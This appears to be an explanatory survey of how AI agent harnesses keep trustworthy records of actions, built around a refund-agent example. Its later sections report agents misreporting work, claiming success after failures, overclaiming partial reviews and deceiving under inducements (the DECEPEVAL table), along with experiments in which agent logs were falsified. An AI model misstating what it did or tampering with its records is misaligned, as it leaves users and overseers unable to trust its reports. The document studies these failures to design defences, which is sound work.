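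Wang and colleagues also tested Ledger's two parts separately. GPT-5 mini solved 281 tasks without Ledger, 320 with only the record in the prompt, 321 with only the check on commands, and 321 with both. With MiniMax, the record added only 6 solved tasks but cut the number of model calls by about 30%, while the check added 23 solved tasks and barely changed the number of calls.

A refund agent would need nearly the opposite rules. Ledger suppresses repeated reads and allows commands that change things, because an agent fixing a bug has good reasons to edit the same file twice. A refund agent can safely repeat an order lookup, but the harness should stop it from repeating a payment.

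Both this study and the LedgerAgent study left the agent's history in place. Their gains therefore show that a record helps a model that could, in principle, find the same facts earlier in its prompt. They don't measure how well a record makes up for turns that the harness has dropped. Liu's planning task comes closer to measuring that, because it used a message to restore facts that truncation had removed.

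### Logging an action before it runs

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, a system from Meta, put the record at the centre of the agent. Separate programs communicate through a shared log that they can add to but not rewrite:

1. One program sends the history to the model and writes the action that the model proposes to the log.
2. One or more voters, which can be fixed rules or models, read the proposal and log their votes.
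3. Another program counts the votes and logs a decision to go ahead or stop.
4. If the decision is to go ahead, a fourth program executes the action and logs the result.

Only one action can be in progress at a time, so after a crash, the only action whose outcome is unknown is an approved one without a result. LogAct doesn't repeat it automatically. The restarted program logs that it has recovered, and the model then proposes ways to find out what happened and to finish or undo the work. These proposals also need votes. The old program may still be running, so outside services need either a way to block it or protection against duplicate requests, such as idempotency keys.

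Balakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated recovery with an agent that was calculating checksums for 2,000 folders. They stopped it after 1,184 because it was slow. A recovery agent read the log, counted the lines in the output file, rewrote the slow code and processed only the remaining 816 folders. This was a single run of a task that is harmless to repeat. The recovery agent also needed the output file to learn how much had been done. After a crash during a refund, it would similarly have to check with the payment service whether the refund had gone through.

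Delaying actions gives the harness more time to catch duplicates. *Cordon* (2026) delays irreversible effects until it can check the task as a whole. A refund agent built this way could hold all its refunds until the end, so that the harness could detect two for the same complaint before issuing any, although customers would wait longer for their money.

### What a ledger costs

How many tokens this adds depends on what the harness stores. The short refund record adds almost nothing, but LedgerAgent puts every record it has looked up into the prompt in full. The refund agent's order records are 1,700 tokens each, so 18 of them would take up 30,600 tokens. With the system prompt and the employee's message, that exceeds the cap of 32,200 before the harness adds any history. Uddin and colleagues report a token overhead of 0.0%, but acknowledge that the ledger makes the prompt longer. The 0.0%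 probably means that LedgerAgent needs no extra model calls.

Developers also have to design the ledger. LedgerAgent needs a list of where each tool's results belong, and its developers wrote 28 checks by hand: 12 for retail, 10 for airlines and 6 for telecom. The company using the agent has to test each check and update it when the company's policy changes, and the checks don't cover rules that nobody has turned into code.

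Some facts don't fit any of the ledger's fields. The refund agent's ledger may have fields for an order number, an amount and a status, but none for a customer's former surname that an order was placed under, or for an employee's remark that a regular customer deserves some leniency. A free-text field would hold both, but the model would have to decide what to write there, and it could omit or distort a fact, as it can in a summary.

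## When an action record can be trusted as ground truth

The refund agent's ledger contains the line "Complaint 2, order 1182: $80 ALREADY PAID in turn 3", which the harness gives the model as fact. The model can safely treat the refund as done if six things are true:

1. The harness wrote the entry, not the model.
2. Every action passes through the harness, so the record is complete.
3. The payment service's report of success means that the refund went through.
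4. The refund still stands.
5. The entry reached the model unaltered.
6. What the model then says and does agrees with the entry.

If each of these held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 94% of the time.

### Results from a killed script

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case where a compaction summary took the place of such an entry. In July 2026, a user had Claude Code run a script that sent queries to an outside service and saved the answers to a file. The first two queries succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal. The system then killed the script for running too long, before it had saved those results. Claude Code compacted the history, and the summary listed both queries as completed, with their results. A new session with a different model accepted the summary, as did the user and a separate Claude chat.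 When the user later opened the output file, it contained no successful results.

The session recorded that the script ended with exit code 143, which means that something outside the script had stopped it, but the summary left this out. The mistake would have been prevented if the harness had written an entry with the exit code and passed it unchanged to the next session.

The paper overstates the error when it says that the summary fabricated results. The service had answered both queries, but the summary wrongly treated the answers as saved. The account also doesn't explain why the output file contained 11 failed queries when the script supposedly died before writing to it. Another run may have written them.

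The paper reports three more cases from the same user over the same two days. In one, a database synchronisation had been failing silently for twenty days while the model reported that the system was working. In another, the model assumed that a lookup function had been applied when it had never run. In the third, it presented a file listing that was weeks out of date as current. The descriptions mention neither a killed process nor a summary, so the claim about compaction rests on one incident. The paper lists steps for reproducing that incident but gives no results from repeated attempts, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

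The paper compares the problem to a database commit. A database counts a transaction as complete only after writing a commit record to permanent storage, regardless of what a program saw before then. Similarly, a summary should keep each command's exit code with its output and mark an interrupted command's results as unconfirmed until someone checks the file.

The comparison to a database works for files but is risky for refunds, because a database can discard uncommitted changes after a crash, while a harness can't take back money that has already been sent. If the killed script had been sending refunds, the terminal output would have been better evidence than the missing file. An agent that took the missing file to mean no refunds had gone out would have paid those customers again.

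*Prune the Summary, Not the History* examined 26,881 entries in ordinary summaries written with OpenClaw's prompt. It found no source in the tool results or the previous summary for at most 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open tasks and 86.1% of pending user requests. The last two figures are high partly because the user's original request didn't count as a source. Still, a summary seems much more reliable for order numbers than for what remains to be done. Deleting the unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by between 2.1% and 8.9%.

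### A signed log with an email missing

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained (each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one), and both the signature and the chain verify. But the log lists only three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, recorded four from the agent's account.

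The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record can't show which happened unless it also identifies the program that sent the email. Zhao and colleagues invented the case for teaching, so it isn't evidence of how often logs miss actions.

They also prove that signing a log, which protects the entries it contains, cannot show that no entries are missing. Two histories can produce the same signed log even if, in one of them, the agent also sent an email that it never logged. Anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict about both histories, so they can never confirm that the log is complete.

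For the refund agent, missing entries are the more dangerous kind, because the agent can pay complaint 7 when the record shows no refund for it. An employee may have already refunded that customer by hand. An agent that can run programs might also pay customers from inside a script, and the harness would then record one command instead of the individual refunds.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. In 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had requested. SWE-agent had refused the responses containing those calls, for example because a response contained several calls at once, and recorded neither the responses nor the refusals. The list of executed actions was still correct, because the refused calls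 never ran, but a reader couldn't tell that anything was missing.

Dai and colleagues then made the coding agent Aider falsify its own record in 28 runs, omitting a response in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed verification every time. A second log, kept outside the harness at its connections to the model and the operating system, exposed all 28 falsifications. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

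The second log has to cover effects as well as messages. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the record, so the log of messages to the model contained the same false results. The exit codes recorded by the operating system revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

The payment service's own list of refunds already gives the shop a second log. Comparing it with the ledger would reveal refunds missing from the ledger and refunds that the ledger lists but the service never made.

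### When "success" is wrong or out of date

A tool can report success without having done what the agent asked. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls this a silent failure and gives the example of a search that ignores one of its filters. For actions that change something, it proposes reading the data back to check for the change, but doesn't test this.

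*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives each action a check that only reads data and returns true, false or unknown. The check needs "unknown" because some systems take time to show a change. For example, a payment service might accept a refund on Monday, and the customer's bank might reject it on Wednesday. On Monday, the harness can confirm only that the service accepted the request, so "accepted by the payment service" would be a more accurate entry than "already paid".

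Agents often don't notice faulty data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of the runs with tool faults ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The agent typically accepted the faulty data the first time it saw it. A second model that checked the agent's work against the tool outputs reduced these fabrications.

An entry can also be accurate when the harness writes it but become outdated. If an employee reverses the $80 refund, "paid in turn 3" is still true, but the customer no longer has the money. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studied a similar problem with memories that cite a source. The citation stays correct after a newer record replaces the source, so checking the citation doesn't reveal the change. The agent finds the correction only if it uses one of its limited checks on that memory.

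### Agents that report actions they didn't take

An agent's report to its user can be wrong even when the record of its actions is correct. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told its user a flight booking was complete without verifying the confirmation. The agent also created two calendar events marked "confirmed", so the unsupported claim led to further actions.

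*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user reports, 10.3% of those it collected, in which an agent misstated what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. The reports describe failures, so they don't show how often agents misstate their actions in ordinary runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench by eight models, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, or 6.2% of all runs, the agent's closing message claimed success. The agent did so in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result. This suggests that an independent check reduces false claims of success, although one domain isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

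Advani also asked other models to identify the false claims from the transcripts. The best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete, so asking a second model to read the transcript is a weak safeguard.

Agents also misreport work they only partly finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

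The most recent comparison, *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a neutral version and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a reward, a threat, weak oversight or a conflicting goal. When a tool failed, the agent received an explicit error message, so a false claim of success contradicted information in its prompt. The table gives the share of runs judged deceptive in the neutral and then the induced version.

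| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% / 36.8% | 1.6% / 31.7% | 1.5% / 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% / 45.5% | 11.1% / 27.3% | 5.5% / 84.7% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9% / 27.1% | 2.2% / 10.7% | 33.1% / 94.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% / 54.8% | 4.9% / 40.1% | 3.1% / 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% / 66.6% | 13.2% / 28.0% | 54.7% / 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% / 36.0% | 20.4% / 64.4% | 58.3% / 83.3% |
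| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% / 36.2% | 22.2% / 68.1% | 53.1% / 78.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% / 78.4% | 7.2% / 43.5% | 50.5% / 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% / 80.6% | 4.3% / 21.9% | 21.7% / 99.5% |

The neutral tool-use rates, which range from 2% to 24%, are the most relevant to the refund agent. Xu and colleagues built the tasks around situations that invite a false report, so the rates in routine work should be lower. In the long tasks, new facts required the agent to revise earlier statements, and several models often failed to do so honestly even without an inducement.

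The induced rates are harder to interpret because some inducements come close to an instruction. In one scenario, the agent's department wants it to preserve the original conclusion without reopening a review, so a model that obeys may count as deceptive. More inducements didn't always increase deception. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tool-use runs with one inducement and 19.3% with four, because it refused more often with four. Another Claude model judged all the runs, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 97% of a sample of 100.

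An operator can avoid some of this risk by having the harness generate the employee's list of completed refunds directly from the ledger, so that the model writes only the explanations.

### Tool receipts

If the model does write the report, a program can check its claims against records that the model can't forge. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes such a system:

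1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness creates a receipt containing an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and some key facts from the output. It also contains hashes of the input and the output, which are short fingerprints that change if the text changes.
3. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives.
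4. The harness sends the model the output and the receipt's identifier.
5. The model writes its answer and labels each claim, for example as direct output or an inference, with the identifier of the receipt it relies on.
6. A program looks up each receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded counts and facts. The user sees the answer with a trust label.

If the refund agent claims it refunded complaint 5 and cites an invented receipt, the program won't find the receipt and will flag the claim.

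The signature is

$$\text{HMAC}_K(\text{identifier},\ \text{tool},\ \text{input hash},\ \text{output hash},\ \text{time}),$$

where *K* is the secret key and HMAC is a standard function for computing such signatures. Basu says that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but this formula doesn't include that number or the key facts. A careful program would have to recompute both from the original output, which the signature does protect through its hash.

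Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios, 1,200 of which contained an inserted false claim. The system detected 91% of the false claims, raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The detection rate was 94.2% for invented tool calls, 91.3% for false claims that a search found nothing, 89.1% for wrong facts, 87.6% for wrong counts, 82.3% for inferences presented as facts and 78.4% for invented sources. Each type had the same number of scenarios, so the overall rate should equal the average of these six rates, but that average is 87%, not the reported 91%. Real agents' false claims may also be subtler than the inserted ones.

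A receipt proves that a particular call returned a particular output, if the reader trusts the harness. The same key creates and verifies the signature, so anyone who holds it can also forge a receipt. Receipts protect the shop against false claims in the model's output, but not against a harness that signs false records, whether by mistake or by design.

A signed receipt doesn't prove that the output was true. If the payment service wrongly returns "success", the harness will sign a valid receipt for that output. The receipt also doesn't prove that the agent's answer follows from the output. The refund agent could cite a genuine receipt for an order lookup but misapply the shop's policy and wrongly conclude that the customer is owed $150.

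### Tying each claim to its source

An agent can also attach a genuine receipt to the wrong claim. Suppose it refunded $80 for complaint 2, then claims to have refunded $80 for complaint 5 and cites the receipt from complaint 2. A program that checks only that the receipt is valid and the amounts match would accept the claim.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes one hash over the exact words of the claim, their position in the agent's output, the passage in the source, the sequence of events that led to the answer, and the version of the source that the agent read. Moving a receipt to a different claim, run or source version changes at least one of these, so the hash no longer matches.

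The method detected 1,275 of 1,280 such swaps in tests. Most of these detections depended on the joint hash. When Hu and colleagues moved claims between answers, a citation plus a separate log caught 18% of the swaps, adding a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the full method caught 99%. Recording the version also lets an auditor identify outdated sources by comparing what the agent read with the current version.

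Hu and colleagues distinguish between whether a receipt is intact and whether the source supports the claim. Their program rejected all 144 receipts they had damaged. But a simple test of support, which accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source, accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. A stricter test that also looked for conflicting numbers, names and contradictions still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a larger set. The method also assumes that the software recording the run can be trusted, a weakness it shares with Basu's receipts.

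### Is it enough to beat the model's memory?

One reply to all these objections is that a record doesn't need to be perfect, because without it the agent would have to rely on a shortened history or its own notes. In Rozanov and Rei's experiment, the agent's notes differed from the simulation's state 12% of the time.

This is a good reason to keep a ledger, but not to present every entry as certain. An agent that is unsure whether it has paid a customer may look up the order, but an entry that reads "ALREADY PAID" gives it a reason not to. Suppose an agent's memory is wrong in 12% of cases, but the agent always checks it and catches 95% of the errors. The agent then acts on a wrong belief in 0.6% of cases. If a ledger is wrong in only 1% of cases but the agent never checks it, the agent acts on a wrong belief in 1% of cases, which is more often than with the less reliable memory.

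Errors in the record can also last longer. If the ledger wrongly lists a refund as paid, the harness repeats the error in every later prompt, and the customer never receives the money.

### When another check is worth a step

Checking the environment again is worthwhile if

$$q\,d\,L>c,$$

where *q* is the probability that the entry is wrong, *d* is the probability that the check reveals this, *L* is the loss from acting on the wrong entry, and *c* is the cost of the check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes a similar argument. The same memory can justify going ahead, checking first or declining to act, depending on the action and the cost of being wrong.

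For the refund agent, token cost is rarely a reason to skip a check. Another order lookup halfway through a 40-call run adds less than 3 cents of input at the cached Opus 5.5 prices. If $80 is at stake and the lookup always reveals an error, it pays for itself when more than about one entry in 2,700 is wrong. The step limit matters more. At two turns per complaint, the agent can handle 20 complaints in 40 turns, but only 13 if it spends an extra turn checking each one.

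The agent should therefore save its checks for entries that are both doubtful and harmful if wrong, such as refunds sent just before a crash and complaints that an employee may have handled separately. A check has little value if it relies on the same faulty ledger, or if the payment service hasn't yet processed a delayed refund.

In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents' claims to have finished a three-dimensional design were more often correct when they had to measure the design first. The share of correct claims rose from 64.1% to 96.0%. The number of attempts in which an agent produced a valid shape and claimed to be done even though the design was wrong fell from 22 of 156 to 5 of 156.

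*Outcome Monitors* (2026) found that warnings after a suspicious result helped where a silent failure would have blocked the task, but had no measurable net effect on a benchmark of simulated apps. The warnings appeared to help by listing other tools to try, rather than by explaining what had gone wrong.

The harness can run some checks without a model turn. For example, before sending a refund, it can check the payment service for an existing refund for that complaint and call the model only if the result contradicts the ledger.
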